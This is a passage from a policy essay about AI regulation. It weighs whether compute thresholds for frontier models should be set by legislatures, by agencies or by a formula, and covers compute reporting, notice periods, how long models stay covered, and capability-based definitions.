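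A very broad power carries a different legal risk. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, a test so easy to meet that the Supreme Court has struck down statutes under it only twice, both times in 1935. But in a 2019 dissent, Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed that Congress should make all the relevant policy decisions and leave agencies to fill in the details. If a majority adopted his view, a federal law would have to state the purpose of its threshold.

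### The case for a legislature

The best argument for keeping the power in a legislature relies on the same distinction between policy and detail, because the aim of a threshold is a policy choice. A threshold should rise if it is meant to cover the leading models and fall if it is meant to cover a fixed level of capability, and no measurement can settle which aim is right. That choice determines which companies bear the costs and which risks the public bears, and voters can remove legislators who choose badly. Courts also have fewer grounds for striking down a number in a statute than one in a regulation.

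This argument is strong against giving an agency an unclear aim, but weaker against letting it calculate the threshold once legislators have chosen the aim. If the law is meant to cover models trained with at least a tenth of the largest run's compute, legislators have no new political question to decide when the threshold rises from 5 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^27 a year later. Requiring a bill for each change mostly gives opponents of the law, or of the change, another chance to bargain.

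Each design falls short of this division of labour. SB 53 has a fairly clear aim but no agency to carry it out. SB 1047 had an agency with a duty to act, but the bill's aim required difficult judgements about risk. The Commission has the power to change the threshold and can defend moving it either way, so it makes more of the political choice than the legislature's defenders would like.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful AI instead of individual models, which would avoid the dispute. It warns that updating the criteria for model-based rules may itself prove difficult. The number of these businesses changes more slowly than the number of large models. But legislators would still need a figure for company size or spending, and inflation and industry growth would make it outdated too. A company-based rule would also miss small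 developers with dangerous models.

### A threshold set by formula

A formula would change the threshold without anyone having to act. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a slowly rising threshold would confine the duties to a few developers that can afford them. *The Limits of Thresholds*, by the AI company Cohere, also suggests dynamic thresholds and clearer rules for counting compute.

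The simplest version covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would have solved the problem of tenfold growth and kept working through three years of inaction. It would have made the dangerous small model harder to cover, because the threshold would have risen further above it every year. Heim and Koessler think regulators should be able to adjust even this kind of threshold as they learn more about risk, which again raises the question of who holds that power.

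#### Reliable compute figures

The formula needs a reliable compute figure for the largest run, which developers often keep secret. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the industry has no standard for measuring, auditing or reporting compute. Outsiders can estimate a run's compute from benchmark scores, but their estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. If they estimate a run at 5 × 10^27, an error of that size would put the correct threshold between 2.3 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27.

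A law could require developers to report their compute confidentially, and the companies that rent out processors could confirm the figures from the chip-hours they bill. But if the regulator published a threshold of exactly one tenth of the largest run, anyone could multiply by ten to find that run's compute. To avoid this, the regulator could round the threshold or base it on the average of the five largest runs, though this would make it less precise. The regulator would also need a way to estimate runs in countries where developers don't have to report to it.

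#### Notice for developers

Developers plan large runs many months ahead, so they need notice of a new threshold. Suppose the regulator calculates the threshold once a year and gives six months' notice. With fivefold growth, the threshold would be 1/22 of the largest run when it took effect and about 1/112 when its replacement took effect. If the regulator instead calculated it every quarter and gave three months' notice, it would stay between 1/15 and 1/22.

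Developers have less need for long notice when the threshold tracks the largest training run so far. The largest run can only grow, so each update would raise the threshold and release developers from duties, and they could benefit immediately. The regulator would have to lower the threshold only if it found that it had overestimated the largest run. A rule letting developers rely on the threshold in force when training began could protect them from such a correction.

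#### Models already covered

Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 new models a year. If every model stayed covered permanently, about 45 would accumulate in three years, and the regulator's workload would keep growing. If models lost coverage as soon as the threshold rose above their training compute, the workload would stay fairly stable, but some models would lose coverage while still dangerous and widely used.

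Arnold and Bernardo suggest exemptions for models that have gone out of use or have not materially contributed to a specific risk after months of deployment. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* considers a related approach from American chemicals law, which treats a substance as new until it is on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known substances. Similarly, a model would leave the frontier category once officials understood its capabilities and risks, regardless of the size of the latest training run. This would be safer than removing models automatically, but somebody would again have to decide on each model.

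#### Choosing the formula

A formula tied to the largest training run also depends on training compute continuing to matter. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) argues that gains from larger initial training runs may be running out and that companies are turning to methods that use more compute when a model answers. If the largest run stopped growing, the threshold would stop rising and more developers would reach it. Epoch AI still estimates fivefold annual growth, so this remains a future risk.

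Legislators who want to cover a fixed level of capability would need the opposite formula, one that lowers the threshold as methods improve. They could define the threshold in "effective compute", for example as the amount needed to match 10^25 FLOP at 2023 efficiency. After three years it would be 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP if efficiency improved 1.6-fold a year, but 4.6 × 10^22 if it improved sixfold. There is no agreed way to measure that rate, so whoever chose the estimate would in effect set the threshold.

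In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes dropping the reliance on compute and having Congress direct the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write, and regularly update, a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Illinois and New York now use the same compute threshold as California, and a federal definition could keep the states consistent. Transformer objects that measuring capabilities directly would require expensive tests for every new model, including those from start-ups. A compute threshold could limit the tests to larger models, but unless it were very low, the dangerous model trained for $4 million would not be tested.
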